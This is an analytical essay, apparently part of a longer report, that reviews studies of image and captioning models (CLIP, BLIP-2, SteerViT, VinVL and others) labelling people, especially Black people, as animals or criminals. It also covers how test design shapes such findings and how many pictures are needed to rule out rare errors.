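OpenAI's researchers named their 21 classes but did not publish the exact phrases they gave to CLIP. The wording matters because "animal" and "a photo of an animal" produce different vectors, and so different similarities to the same image. In *CLIP FairFace Classification*, a programmer who tried to reproduce OpenAI's results on the same dataset had to guess the phrases. With simple ones such as "a photo of a black man", the released ViT-L/14 model identified gender correctly for 95.1% of people on average, compared with the 97.0% OpenAI reported. The difference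 was largest for Black people, for whom the programmer got 93.2% and OpenAI reported 96.7%.

Al Sahili and colleagues used those phrases when they repeated the test with animal and crime labels. They used the same 21 classes, about the same number of FairFace pictures and the released ViT-L/14 model. CLIP gave crime labels to 13% of the people, close to the average of about 15% across the groups in OpenAI's table. It gave non-human labels to 0%, rounded to the nearest whole number.

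This is the most serious reason to doubt the 4.9%. The difference may come from the phrases, from how each team cropped the faces, or from changes between the model OpenAI tested and the one it released. Nobody can tell these explanations apart without the original phrases.

Al Sahili and colleagues checked whether the wording mattered by replacing "a photo of a" with "an image of a" and "portrait of a" in tests on another set of faces. For ViT-L/14, the average gap in similarity between favourable and unfavourable phrases in the crime test changed by up to 0.011, which they considered negligible. However, CLIP multiplies similarities by 100, so a shift of 0.011 between two labels changes the ratio of their probabilities by a factor of about three.

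A small shift in scores can also hide a difference between groups without removing it. Suppose the best human label scores higher than the best animal label by an average of 0.032 for White people and 0.021 for Black people, and that this lead varies within each group in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.02. The animal label would then get the top score for about 5.5% of White people and 14.7% of Black people, close to the rates in OpenAI's test. If new wording added 0.02 to everyone's lead, the rates would fall to about 0.5% and 2.0%. The average difference between the groups would still be 0.011, but a test that counted only top-scoring labels would find few errors in either group.

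These leads are invented, because OpenAI published only the winning labels. *Evaluating CLIP* notes that the distribution of scores can reveal bias whichever label wins. For example, the 0.0% for East Asian people means that no animal label ever won, but one could have come a close second in hundreds of pictures. Later researchers have run similar tests on other models, and their results are easier to compare when they report the similarity scores along with the winning labels.

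## Repeat tests across models, data sizes and groups of people

Between 2022 and 2026, researchers at Meta and several universities ran versions of OpenAI's test on dozens of other models. The share of people given animal labels ranged from almost none to more than 70%, depending on the test. Much of that range is probably due to differences in the photographs, the available labels and the rules for counting errors, so a rate means little outside the test that produced it. Comparisons between groups within one test are more informative, although some gave opposite results for different models.

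### A test for any image model

OpenAI's method needs a model that can compare a picture with a written label, and many image models can't do that. *Fairness Indicators for Systematic Assessments of Visual Feature Extractors*, by Goyal, Romero-Soriano and colleagues at Meta (2022), proposed a test for any model that can return labels or that further training can adapt to do so. The researchers took their labels from ImageNet and sorted them by what they would mean on a picture of a person. They counted "face" and "people" as correct, and "makeup", "beard" and "khimar" (a Muslim head covering) as possibly correct, since these suggest a person without naming one. The harmful labels included "gorilla", "ape", "monkey", "swine", "rat" and "slug", and one related to crime, "prison".

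A team looking for offensive categories, as the ImageNet team did, has no reason to remove "gorilla". Goyal and colleagues counted that label as harmful because their test pictures showed people. They treated "dog" as harmful only in close-up pictures of faces, because someone in an everyday photograph might be holding a dog.

The close-ups came from 2,982 videos of paid participants in five American cities, who stated their own age and gender. Where possible, each person appeared once in bright light and once in dim light. The everyday pictures were about 43,500 crops of people from a public photo collection, and annotators guessed their age and gender. A picture counted as mislabelled if any of the model's top five labels was harmful and had a probability of at least 0.1. This is closer to how a tagging product works than OpenAI's rule, which counted only the top label and set no minimum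 probability.

Goyal and colleagues used the test to compare ways of training a network. Some networks learned from ImageNet's labels and others from 3.6 billion Instagram pictures with hashtags as labels. A third kind, called self-supervised, learned without labels by giving similar outputs for different crops of the same picture. On the close-ups, the self-supervised networks gave the fewest harmful labels and showed smaller differences between groups. On the everyday pictures, the networks trained on Instagram tended to give the largest number of harmful labels, whether or not they had learned from the hashtags, and most of these were animal labels.

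Self-supervised networks trained on a billion Instagram pictures gave fewer harmful labels than those trained on a million, and they labelled more people "face" or "people". But a self-supervised network trained on ImageNet's 1.28 million pictures gave at least as few harmful labels as the best Instagram network, so the choice of pictures seems to have mattered more than their number.

The effect of a network's size depended on how it was trained. Among networks trained on ImageNet's labels, the larger ones tended to give more harmful labels to every group, and the largest was the least likely to give a person a human label. ImageNet's usual 1,000 classes include only three for people, so a network that fits them more closely may get better at naming everything in a picture except the person. Among self-supervised networks, the larger ones had similar or lower rates of harmful labels after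 training on ImageNet, but often higher rates after training on Instagram.

These comparisons use one network for each combination of method, data and size. Training the same network again from a different random start could change the ranking of networks with similar results. Self-supervised networks learn without labels, so they need further training on labelled pictures before they can be tested. If those pictures come from ImageNet, that training may cause some of the errors.

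### Skin tone in Meta's videos

Researchers at Meta later applied a similar test to vision-language models in *The Bias of Harmful Label Associations in Vision-Language Models* (Hazirbas, Sun and colleagues, 2024). They used videos of 5,567 people in seven countries who had stated their own age and gender. Skin tone was judged by appearance on the Fitzpatrick scale, which has six types from lightest to darkest. The researchers cropped a face from each of 26,358 videos and gave the faces to several models, including three sizes of CLIP and the newer BLIP-2, which was also trained to write captions.

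The possible labels were ImageNet's 1,000 classes plus "people" and "face". Twenty of them counted as harmful: 18 kinds of monkey and ape, "pig" and "cockroach". A face counted as harmfully labelled if at least three of a model's top five labels for it were among these twenty. On average, the models harmfully labelled 72.9% of the faces with the darkest skin type and 21.6% of those with lighter skin. BLIP-2's rates were 44.5% and 6.7%.

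Hazirbas and colleagues describe the average gap as nearly fourfold, but their figures give a ratio of 3.4. BLIP-2's ratio is 6.6, and they conclude that its disparity is more than twice as bad as CLIP's. That conclusion depends on using ratios. In percentage points, BLIP-2's gap is smaller (38 against 51), and people with the darkest skin received harmful labels from it less often than from the average model, though they fared worse relative to lighter-skinned people.

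The 72.9% figure is not the chance that a tagging product would call one of these people a monkey. Apart from ImageNet's three classes for people, such as "scuba diver", the only labels that name a human being are "face" and "people", so for most faces at least three of the top five labels would probably name something else. Monkey names are also similar in meaning, so if one scores highly for a face, several others probably will too. A face whose top two labels are "face" and "people" still counts as harmfully labelled if the next three are "macaque", "baboon" and "guenon". The rule can also miss serious errors, such as "gorilla" in first place followed by four items of clothing.

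The rule was the same for every skin tone, however, so it cannot explain the gap by itself. Either the models had learned to place darker faces closer to the names of monkeys, or the videos of darker-skinned people differed in some other way, such as lighting. To address the second possibility, Hazirbas and colleagues point to 245 people who received harmful labels in all their videos. This is weak evidence, because chance could produce a similar number. Participants had almost five videos each on average, so if half of all videos produced harmful labels at random, about 4% of people would have them in every video, close to the 4.4% observed.

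Larger CLIP models did not consistently apply harmful labels more or less often than smaller ones, but they gave these labels higher probabilities. A product that hid low-probability tags would therefore catch fewer of a larger model's mistakes. BLIP-2 gave its harmful labels lower probabilities than any CLIP model did. Probabilities from different models are hard to compare, though, because they depend on how widely each model's similarity scores are spread as well as on which label ranks first.

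BLIP-2 was better than CLIP at ordinary tasks, scoring 94.9% against CLIP's 88% on one standard test of matching pictures with captions. But its ratio between skin tones was larger, so a model can improve on such tests without treating people more equally. A comparison with one newer model cannot show how often that happens.

### More web data and the label "criminal"

OpenCLIP, a project that trains CLIP's designs on public data, offers some designs in two versions, one trained on LAION-400M and one on the larger LAION-2B-en. In *The Dark Side of Dataset Scaling*, Birhane, Dehdashtian and colleagues (2024) tested 14 OpenCLIP models on the 597 studio portraits of the Chicago Face Database. They kept OpenAI's four non-human labels and three crime labels, but replaced the race and gender labels with a single label, "human being".

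The sample amounts to fewer than 14 independent models, because ten of the 14 are snapshots from consecutive rounds of training, two for each of five designs. Only three designs came in both data sizes: ViT-B/32 and ViT-B/16, with about 150 million parameters each, and ViT-L/14, with 428 million.

Non-human labels almost never scored highest. When Birhane and colleagues compared the two data sizes, the rates of these labels changed in only three cases, all with ViT-B/32. "Gorilla" fell by 1.1 percentage points for Black men, "orangutan" by 0.96 for Black women and "chimpanzee" by 1.8 for Latina women. The database has 93 portraits of Black men, 104 of Black women and 56 of Latina women, so each change amounts to one portrait. The abstract's claim that non-human labels became less likely as the training data grew is based on little more than these three portraits.

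Birhane and colleagues contradict their own figures in one passage of the results. After reporting that scores for non-human labels were close to zero, they write that none of the models correctly chose "human being" and that the models chose the non-human labels instead. But ViT-B/32 chose "human being" often enough for the label's rate among Asian men to rise by 65 points, and most of the models' wrong answers were "criminal" or "suspicious person". Birhane and colleagues also misdescribe OpenAI's test, giving 14% as the rate at which Black people received any of the seven offensive labels. That figure covered only the non-human labels, and the rate for all seven was 30.8%.

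The larger dataset had a much bigger effect on the crime labels. The table shows how often ViT-L/14 chose "criminal" after training on each dataset, and how the rates for two other labels changed in percentage points. The changes come from a separate chart whose figures differ from the rates by up to two points, so the rows do not add up exactly.

| Group | "Criminal", 400M | "Criminal", 2B | Change in "suspicious person" | Change in "human being" |
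|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black men | 12.4% | 77.4% | −65 | +1 |
| Latino men | 1.9% | 71.2% | −75 | +6 |
| White men | 8.1% | 61.3% | −52 | −2 |
| Asian men | 0.0% | 28.8% | −79 | +50 |
| Black women | 21.2% | 41.3% | −5 | −15 |
| Latina women | 3.6% | 39.3% | +5 | −41 |
| White women | 2.2% | 23.3% | +34 | −56 |
| Asian women | 0.0% | 7.0% | −18 | +11 |

The abstract reports increases of 65% and 69% for Black and Latino men, but these are percentage-point increases. The rate became about six times as high for Black men and 37 times as high for Latino men.

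Among Black, Latino and White men, "suspicious person" fell by about as much as "criminal" rose, while "human being" changed little. For most of them, the larger dataset replaced one insult with another. For White and Latina women, "human being" fell by 56 and 41 points respectively, and many of them got a correct label from the first model but an offensive one from the second. White women had the largest loss of correct labels, even though Latino and Black men were the worst affected by the "criminal" label.

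The two smaller designs showed the opposite trend. With more data, the rate at which they labelled Black men "criminal" fell from 89.0% to 49.5% in ViT-B/16 and from 99.5% to 79.6% in ViT-B/32. The 2023 study by Birhane and colleagues concentrated on ViT-L/14, so the newer results are a useful check on any general claim that more web data makes models more racist.

It is also uncertain how much of the change came from the amount of data. Birhane and colleagues acknowledge that batch size and the number of training rounds probably affected the results too, and that someone could easily reverse the results by choosing other labels or a different synonym for "human being". They reply that they followed the standard published procedure, used easy portraits and still found large biases. That is a fair defence of the finding that these models give crime labels to people in plain portraits, but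 a weaker defence of the claim that the larger dataset caused the change.

### Why Meta found monkeys and Birhane found criminals

Hazirbas and Birhane published separate studies in the same year and tested models with the same designs, but one found harmful animal labels on most of the darkest-skinned people and the other found almost none on anyone. The counting rule alone could produce much of that difference. Suppose a model gives a face the following similarities.

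| Label | Similarity |
|---|---|
| "face" | 0.250 |
| "people" | 0.240 |
| "human being" | 0.239 |
| "macaque" | 0.235 |
| "baboon" | 0.234 |
| "guenon" | 0.233 |
| every other label | 0.220 |

The model processes the picture identically in both tests, but the label lists differ. Meta's list does not include "human being", so the top five are "face", "people" and three monkey labels, and the face counts as harmfully labelled. On Birhane's list, which has neither "face" nor the three monkey labels, "human being" comes first by a wide margin, and the face counts as correctly labelled.

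The label lists also affect which insulting labels a model can assign. Half of Birhane's eight labels describe human beings, three of them as criminals or suspects. "Criminal" refers to a person, so it can match a portrait of a stranger in a grey T-shirt better than "gorilla" can, even though it is a false description. Meta's list has no equivalent of "criminal", and apart from "face" and "people", nearly all its labels are for animals or things.

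The pictures and training data differed too. Birhane's portraits had even lighting and a plain background, while pose, resolution and lighting could vary in Meta's videos. Meta tested CLIP models of the kind OpenAI trained on its private dataset, and Birhane tested models trained on LAION. Neither team changed these conditions one at a time. A researcher could do so without training a new model, by running both label lists on both sets of faces with the same models.

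Until someone does, the near-zero rates are good evidence only that these models very rarely choose an animal label for a well-lit portrait when the list of labels includes a plain word for a human being. This agrees with what OpenAI found when it added "child" as a label for the youngest faces. The rates don't show that the link between dark skin and primates has disappeared, because they count only the label each model scores highest.

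### Other languages

Al Sahili, Patras and Purver (2025), in *Breaking Language Barriers or Reinforcing Bias?*, translated OpenAI's 21 labels into nine other languages. They tested three multilingual versions of CLIP on FairFace and on another collection of 4,934 faces. In English, the models gave non-human labels to between 0.05% and 0.39% of the faces, far below OpenAI's 4.9% and close to the 0% that the same researchers had found when they repeated OpenAI's test on CLIP itself.

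The rates of non-human labels ranged from 0.02% to 4.91% across all the languages, and most were under 1%. Xhosa, a language of southern Africa, had the highest rate in five of the six combinations of model and face collection. On FairFace, for example, the model M-CLIP gave non-human labels to 0.4% of faces in English and 3.8% in Xhosa. The faces and the image network were the same both times, so the difference must come from how the model handled the words.

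Web text in Xhosa is scarce, and Al Sahili and colleagues translated with a language model, which may have made mistakes. If the tested model had learned the phrase for "Black woman" or "White man" poorly, it would match that phrase to the right faces less well and be more likely to choose "animal". It had still learned something about the phrases, because it chose non-human labels less often than the 19% expected from picking at random among the 21 labels.

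The published non-human rates show that a user's language can change how often a model mislabels people. A developer who tested M-CLIP only in English would have missed most of the problem. Because the rates are not broken down by race, they do not show whether Black people receive a larger share of the errors in Xhosa than in English.

### Models that point at people

A newer kind of model marks the part of a picture that a phrase refers to. In *When Pointing Becomes Profiling*, Azizi, Razmara and colleagues (2026) used one such model, SteerViT, to reverse the usual test. They showed it four people at once with a phrase that described none of them, and recorded which person it marked. Many of the people were computer-generated and identical except for race, and each appeared in every position. Lighting, clothes and expression therefore could not explain a preference among them, whereas they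 could in OpenAI's test.

SteerViT favoured the Black person 12.8 percentage points more often for "the monkey" than for "the dog" (confidence interval 11.1 to 14.5 points). This comparison matters because SteerViT might favour the Black person for any word that describes nobody in the image. In 1,026 real photographs that showed a Black person and someone of another race, the effect of non-human phrases was smaller, at 2.3 points.

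The result depends on wording. Azizi and colleagues tried four other ways of phrasing the request. The Black person was picked more often for "monkey" than for "dog" in three of the four, but less often for "monkey" than for "person", also in three of the four. On real faces from FairFace, primate words had an effect of 3.3 points, but the confidence interval included zero once it accounted for the choice of words.

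The effect also varies between versions of SteerViT. It was 0.6 points in the version that uses the image network from SigLIP, and −0.1 points in the version that uses the one from SigLIP 2. Both are Google's successors to CLIP. In another version, the effect was 9 points in the other direction. These figures don't show how SigLIP itself would label a face, because SteerViT uses only its image network and learns separately how to connect it with words.

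Azizi and colleagues ran the same comparison on other pointing models. Meta's SAM 3 showed a weaker effect of 5.3 points (interval 0.3 to 10.2). CLIPSeg and Grounding-DINO showed effects of about 2 points, which could be chance. The generative model Qwen2.5-VL correctly returned "there are none" for both "the monkey" and "the dog", an output CLIP cannot produce.

SteerViT cannot answer "nothing here" either, because its formula always divides 100% of its attention among the parts of the picture. Azizi and colleagues added an output for "nothing here" and trained the model to spread its attention evenly when a phrase gave no reason to prefer anyone. The difference between "the monkey" and "the dog" fell from 12.8 points to zero, and the model located ordinary objects and people almost as accurately as before. Both changes were necessary, because when the researchers trained the model only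 to choose "nothing here", it did so well, but crime words still drew its attention towards Black people as strongly as before.

### Gender, age, covered faces and disability

The skin-tone gap was in the same direction in every model that Hazirbas and colleagues tested, but the direction of the gender differences varied. CLIP's ViT-B/32 gave harmful labels to 57.5% of cisgender women (women who are not transgender) and 27.5% of cisgender men, while BLIP-2 gave them to 33.6% of the women and 45.7% of the men. The researchers combined transgender and non-binary participants into one group, whose rate was 39.8% for CLIP and 46.1% for BLIP-2.

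The results for age also differed between models. The CLIP models gave more harmful labels to middle-aged and older adults, while BLIP-2 gave more to younger adults. In OpenAI's test, which used a different list of labels, children and teenagers received harmful labels most often. Age or gender results from one model or list therefore don't reliably predict the results from another.

Face masks greatly reduced harmful labels in all the models, and glasses, beards and moustaches reduced them too. Hazirbas and colleagues suggest that the models rely on the nose and mouth when they choose a monkey label. Alternatively, the models may be labelling the covering itself. ImageNet has classes for sunglasses, ski masks and gas masks, and if three of these were in the top five, too few places would remain for the face to count as harmfully labelled. The reduction for beards fits the researchers' explanation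 better, because none of ImageNet's 1,000 classes is for beards. Comparing the same people with and without a mask would help to distinguish the two explanations.

None of these studies gives rates for disabled people, and Al Sahili and colleagues say that their test left out disability and caste, among other subjects. The earlier comparison of people with and without Down syndrome measured errors in age and gender, not animal labels. Most of the tests also use portraits or cropped faces, which don't show a wheelchair, an artificial limb or an unusual posture. Given Google's warning about its home cameras and people who crawl, a person who moves close to the ground because of a disability might often be mistaken for an animal, and a test on cropped faces could not detect this.

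## Human judgement of free-form tags and captions

Testers of CLIP had to write a list of labels first, and the list partly determined what they found. A model that writes its own captions uses no such list, and might describe a courier as "a man with a parcel", "a blue jacket" or "a large ape". No tester could write down every unsuitable phrase in advance, so someone has to look at the picture and judge whether the caption suits the person in it.

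### Which descriptions do harm

Katzman, Wang and colleagues (2023) offer a vocabulary for judging image tags in *Taxonomizing and Measuring Representational Harms*. They describe four ways tags can cast a social group as inferior, and a related problem in which people lose their say in how others classify them.

| Harm | What the system does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Reifying social groups | Treats a social category as a fixed fact that anyone can see | Sorting every face into one of two genders |
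| Stereotyping | Repeats an over-general belief about a group | "Nurse" on a picture of a female doctor |
| Demeaning | Implies that a group deserves less respect | "Gorilla" on a picture of Black people |
| Erasing | Fails to recognise a group or things important to its identity | No "person" tag on pictures of people wearing hijabs |
| Denying self-identification | Gives someone an identity without asking | Tagging people by gender without their consent |

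Denying self-identification harms individuals, but Katzman and colleagues define the other four types of harm as harms to groups. On their account, tagging a Black person as "gorilla" harms all Black people, including those who never hear about the picture, because it affects how others regard them.

A caption or tag set that omits a person is harder to classify than one that calls a person a gorilla. Katzman and colleagues classify a missing "person" tag as erasing, but they classify a system that applies "human" more accurately to white people as demeaning. In *Measuring Representational Harms in Image Captioning*, Wang, Barocas and colleagues (2022) count an unmentioned person as demeaning because they regard the omission as dehumanizing. All four researchers also worked on the tagging paper, so the categories overlap even for people who helped write them. One study's total for "demeaning"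 captions may therefore include omissions that another study puts in a different category. An object label such as "mannequin" on a photograph of a woman could reasonably count as both erasing and demeaning, since it replaces the person with a thing.

Katzman and colleagues also sorted existing tests into five kinds, and the evidence on animal labels includes all of them. Incidence-based tests look for a harmful tag or pairing, and the best-known example is Alciné's album. Distribution-based tests compare how often groups receive a tag, such as "cattle" in the 2015 test of a free tagger. Performance-based tests compare accuracy, as in the counts of portraits that did not receive the tag "person". Perturbation-based tests change one thing in a picture, as AlgorithmWatch did with its overlay on a dark-skinned hand. Internals-based tests examine the network itself, as when OpenAI found a neuron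 that responded to both dark-skinned people and gorillas.

Katzman and colleagues conclude that none of these approaches is definitive alone. They doubt, for example, that anyone could think of all the pairings an incidence-based test should look for, and the test can't find the others. Researchers should use several approaches and state which harm they mean to measure, because the method alone doesn't make that clear.

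### Counting harms in captions

Wang and colleagues tried to count these harms in captions by VinVL, then the top-ranked captioning system. They used 17,360 photographs from COCO, a set of Flickr pictures with five captions each by paid workers, and 14,560 images from Conceptual Captions, a set of web images with cleaned-up alt text. They aimed to develop ways of measuring the harms, not to audit VinVL.

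In one method, Wang and colleagues searched for demeaning words, using WordNet's offensive entries for people and a list of judgemental adjectives. Many words have several meanings, so they made three counts. The lowest included words only if all their meanings were on the lists, the highest included words with at least one meaning on the lists, and the best estimate used each word's most common meaning. For VinVL's COCO captions, the best estimate was zero and the highest count was 977. For Conceptual Captions, the best estimate was 28, the lowest count was 7 and the highest was 613.

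Wang and colleagues give the caption "crazy clown holding a blank sign" as an example of demeaning words. Their search flagged it for the word "clown", which is correct if the picture shows a clown. The search could also miss demeaning labels such as "gorilla" applied to a person, because WordNet's offensive words for people do not include "gorilla".

VinVL used fewer demeaning words than the people who had captioned the same pictures. For Conceptual Captions, the counts were 28 for VinVL and 37 for the human captions, a difference small enough to be chance. For COCO, they were 0 and 58. COCO has five human captions per picture, but even at the human rate VinVL would have produced about a dozen demeaning words. Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to VinVL's less varied captions. A system that writes "a person playing tennis" for every picture of tennis will rarely use a demeaning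 word. Newer models write longer and more varied descriptions, so VinVL's low count is weak evidence about them.

To measure omissions, Wang and colleagues selected COCO pictures in which people filled more than a tenth of the frame, which excludes most passers-by. VinVL's captions left people out 1.1 percentage points more often when annotators judged the largest person to have darker skin, but the 95% confidence interval runs from −0.4 to 2.7 points, so there may be no difference. Conceptual Captions has no list of what each picture contains, so the researchers compared VinVL's captions with the original ones. This produced false alarms, as when their program matched the word "pop" to "father" and wrongly counted him as missing from VinVL's caption.

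The measure closest to Alciné's case counted captions that did at least one of four things: called a Black man a "boy", called a woman a "girl", wrongly mentioned a weapon in a picture of a Black person, or called a Black person an animal. VinVL produced 27 such captions for COCO and 45 for Conceptual Captions, while the human captions for COCO included 178. If the human count covers all five captions per picture, the rates for COCO are similar (0.21% for people and 0.16% for VinVL). Calling a woman a "girl" was the most common of the four. Wang and colleagues do not give a separate figure for animals, and it may have been zero.

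The word "boy" shows why a program cannot do all of this counting. A judge who reads only "a boy holding a racket" cannot tell whether anything is wrong without seeing whether the person in the picture is a child. If he is a Black adult, the judge also has to know that white Americans long addressed Black men as "boy" to deny them the respect due to adults.

Sometimes the judge needs the view of the person described, as well as the picture and the history. According to *Prompt injections as a tool for preserving identity in GAI image descriptions* (2025), most of the AI description tools in its case study assumed that people were male or female, and none mentioned a disability identity by default. A photograph rarely shows that someone is non-binary or autistic, and only that person can say whether a description should mention it. Wang and colleagues recommend that people whom captions have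 harmed or could harm help design the measurements.

In *Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory*, Corvi, Washington and colleagues (2025) distinguish what a language-generating system does with words from the effects of those words. The distinction also applies to captions. An annotator can record that a caption calls a man an animal, but measuring how the caption affects him, or other people's opinion of him, would require a separate study of him or the caption's readers.

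### What a test without errors can rule out

Judges can read thousands of captions but not billions, so they may never encounter a rare error. Suppose a system mislabels a proportion *p* of all pictures. The chance that a random sample of *n* pictures contains no error is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest rate that remains compatible with a clean test, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

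(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*. The last column of the table applies this limit to six billion pictures, the number that people upload to Google Photos every day, according to Google's *Ask Photos*.

| Pictures tested without an error | Highest rate still plausible | Errors per day at that rate |
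|---|---|---|
| 597 | 0.5% | 30 million |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 1.8 million |
| 1 million | 0.0003% | 18,000 |
| 3 billion | 0.0000001% (one in a billion) | 6 |

These are upper limits, and the true number could be zero. They are also too high for labels on people, because many uploads show only food, pets or landscapes. Google (2024) elsewhere describes the same six billion as photos and videos together. But even if the figures were halved or quartered, a company could test 10,000 pictures, find nothing wrong and still release a product that made hundreds of thousands of errors a day. Even one error in a billion would mean about six a day, and in 2015 one user's screenshot caused a scandal.

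The limits are much weaker for a single group. The Chicago Face Database has 104 portraits of Black women, and even if a system mislabelled none of them, its true error rate for that group could plausibly be as high as 2.8%. Comparing groups takes even more pictures. If a system mislabelled one Black person in 10,000 and one white person in 100,000, a test with 10,000 pictures of each would have about a one-in-three chance of finding no errors in either group. With 100,000 of each, the tester could expect about ten errors for Black people and one for white people, which would be fairly convincing evidence of a difference.

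The formula assumes that the test pictures are a random sample of those the product will receive and that errors are independent. The Chicago portraits are not such a sample, and the errors in Alciné's album probably were not independent.

Developers of chatbots face the same mismatch. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) notes that test sets usually contain hundreds or thousands of queries, while models in use process billions a day. Ordinary sampling takes too much computing to be practical for probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, according to *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026). One alternative it examines is to split the rare event into less rare steps and multiply their probabilities.

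For an image tagger, the steps could be rising scores for "gorilla" on pictures of people. If one picture in 1,000 reached the first score, one in 1,000 of those reached the next, and one in 1,000 of those received the tag, the error rate would be one in a billion. A tester could estimate each step from several thousand pictures, but it is hard to find that many that have already reached the higher scores. An image generator could supply them, though the result would then apply to generated pictures and not necessarily to photographs that people take.

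Researchers with full access to a captioning model can also record how probable "gorilla" was even when the model wrote "man", because the model computes a probability for every possible next word. Averaging these probabilities over many pictures would reveal a risk that doesn't appear in the finished captions. The researchers would still have to choose which words to look for, and the average could be far too low if the sample missed a few unusual pictures that account for most of the risk.

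### Looking where errors are likely

Reviewers can find errors with less work by testing the pictures most likely to cause them. For dehumanizing labels, these include dark or blurred photographs and pictures of people who are crouching, lying down, partly hidden or in costume. Suppose that 1% of pictures of people are difficult in these ways, and that a system mislabels one in 10,000 of them but almost none of the rest. The overall error rate is then about one in a million. A random sample of 30,000 pictures would have a 3% chance of including an error, compared with 95% for a sample of 30,000 difficult pictures.

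A targeted test finds errors but doesn't show how often ordinary users encounter them. To convert its result into an overall error rate, the tester has to know what share of users' pictures are difficult, and outsiders usually don't. For language models, *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) similarly distinguishes methods that choose test cases unevenly to estimate overall performance efficiently from its own method, which runs extra tests on prompts that may hide failures missed by a first, shallow test. A company fixing a product before release needs to find the failures more than it needs the estimate, while a regulator comparing two products needs both.

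The difficult pictures should also be equally difficult for every group. In *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking*, Xiang, Andrews and colleagues (2025) collected 10,318 pictures of 1,981 people, who gave consent and described their own ancestry and pronouns. Person detectors were more accurate for people with darker skin in this collection but less accurate for them in an older one. Errors were associated with poses such as lying down, with hugging and with hidden body parts. When Xiang and colleagues used only pictures showing most of the body, the accuracy of the detector they examined no longer differed significantly between skin tones. A tester who finds that a system mislabels crouching Black people therefore needs enough pictures of crouching white people, in similar light, to tell whether race or posture is responsible.

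Such collections are expensive. Xiang and colleagues paid an average of $10.75 for each picture, before legal and checking costs. At that price, 100,000 pictures of each of two groups would cost more than $2 million, and three billion pictures would cost more than $32 billion. Their collection is among the most varied of its kind, but when they grouped the pictures by combination of age, pronoun, ancestry and skin tone, the median group had nine pictures. Even if a system captioned all nine correctly, its error rate for that group could plausibly be 28%.

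Judges should decide before the test how to count animal labels applied to people in costume. "A gorilla on a bicycle" is a natural description of a cyclist in a gorilla suit, and most people who took such a picture would probably enjoy it. The same caption would be degrading if the system had based it on the rider's skin rather than the suit. Without a rule set in advance, judges may excuse a caption for one group that they would condemn for another.

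### Descriptions by current generative models

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have counted how often current generative models describe people as animals or objects. Developers may have done so privately. Published tests of how these models describe people mostly cover stereotypes, tone and guesses about identity.

*VisBias* (2025) had several models write 16 descriptions of each picture of a person, 11,200 per model, and looked for words that appeared significantly more often for one group than for another. "Muslim" appeared only in descriptions of Middle Eastern people, while "doctor" was used mainly for men and "nurse" for women. The models also named the race of Black and Asian people far more often than that of white people. This method could detect an animal word that a model used regularly for one group, but one or two cases in 11,200 descriptions would not be statistically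 significant, even though each could be as serious as Alciné's.

Captions can also seem safe because the test doesn't check for animal or object labels. Girrbach and colleagues checked the captions that a model wrote for people in LAION-400M and judged them safe overall, because they had a positive tone and few crime-related words. Crime words were still nearly three times as common in captions of men as in captions of women. Neither measure would detect a cheerful caption that called a person in a red coat a monkey.

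*PaliGemma 2* (2024), the developer's report on a captioning model, describes a test on FairFace portraits, which OpenAI also used for CLIP. Perspective, a tool that scores how offensive a text is, rated at most 0.39% of the captions for any ethnic group as toxic. People often agree with Perspective about text. In *Uncovering Bias in Large Vision-Language Models at Scale with Counterfactuals* (2024), three of the researchers rated 50 responses, and their ratings were similar to Perspective's. But Perspective scores only the text, so the low figure does not show that the captions fitted the people in the pictures.

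In some tests, the question indicates that the picture contains a person. Xiang and colleagues asked BLIP-2 about the occupations of people in their collection, and some of its answers were "prostitute", "drug dealer" and "thief". When they asked which crimes a person had committed, toxic answers were more common for people of African or Asian ancestry and for those with darker skin. Although these answers were degrading, "gorilla" was an unlikely answer because the questions were about a person's job or crimes, whereas a question such as "What is in this picture?" doesn't indicate that a person is present.

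Blind people rely on these descriptions more than most users and often cannot check them. For *Beyond Visual Perception*, Xie, Yu and colleagues (2025) interviewed 14 blind and low-vision users of Be My AI, an app built on OpenAI's GPT-4, and collected 50 of its descriptions. The identity errors that users reported concerned gender and age. The app had mistaken a hidden ponytail for short hair, and it had called someone "an old woman" because of her grey hair. One user suggested "a woman with grey hair" instead. The sample is far too small to show how often worse errors, such as animal labels, occur. Even if all 50 descriptions had been of people and none had contained an animal label, the true rate could still have been almost 6%.

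The app reported an object behind one woman in the study. She searched, found nothing and asked a sighted person, who confirmed that nothing was there. Checking the description of a stranger across a street would be much harder. Nine of the 14 participants also used the app to photograph animals such as cats, dogs and horses, so a developer could not simply block the names of animals, as Google did with apes. Katzman and colleagues suggest that the makers of a tool for blind users might accept more wrong tags to avoid erasing people, while the makers of a social media app might prefer to remove tags that could demean someone.

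Because human judges are slow and expensive, researchers increasingly use one model to judge another. Panda, Yadav and Malviya (2026), in *Auditing Disability Representation in Vision-Language Models*, used this method on 15 models, the newest from 2025. Each model described 200 computer-generated pictures of people, once after a neutral request and nine times after requests mentioning that the person might have a particular kind of disability. In one example, the neutral request produced a description of someone working at a tidy desk, but when the request mentioned mental health, the same person was described as "seemingly withdrawn and tense".

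A language model then compared each pair of descriptions and flagged unsupported guesses prompted by the mention of a disability in 94% of pairs from Gemma-3-4B, a small Google model, and 41% of those from Gemini 2.5 Flash. GPT-4o's rate was only 3%, but it wholly or partly declined to describe the person in 42%. With more careful instructions, Gemini's rate fell to 1%. Annotators with lived experience of disability largely agreed with the flagging model's judgements, although Panda and colleagues describe a stereotype that people recognised but that model missed.

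The judge read the two descriptions but did not see the picture. That was enough to show what changed when the request mentioned a disability, but if both descriptions had called the person a statue, the judge would have had no change to report. The disability was also only in the request, so the test doesn't show whether a model would mention a wheelchair user or describe only the chair.

A judge that sees the picture could catch more of these errors, but it might also repeat them. If the captioning model labels a crouching woman in poor light as a dog, a judge trained on similar pictures may do the same. Judges from different companies can also misjudge harm in the same ways. *StereoTales* (2026), a study of text models, found that the models underestimated the harm people saw in some stereotypes about income, education and employment, and overestimated it for gender. The pattern was similar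 in models from American, European and Chinese companies, so agreement among several judges would be weaker evidence than it appears.

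## Whether a filter that reads only the text can catch the harm

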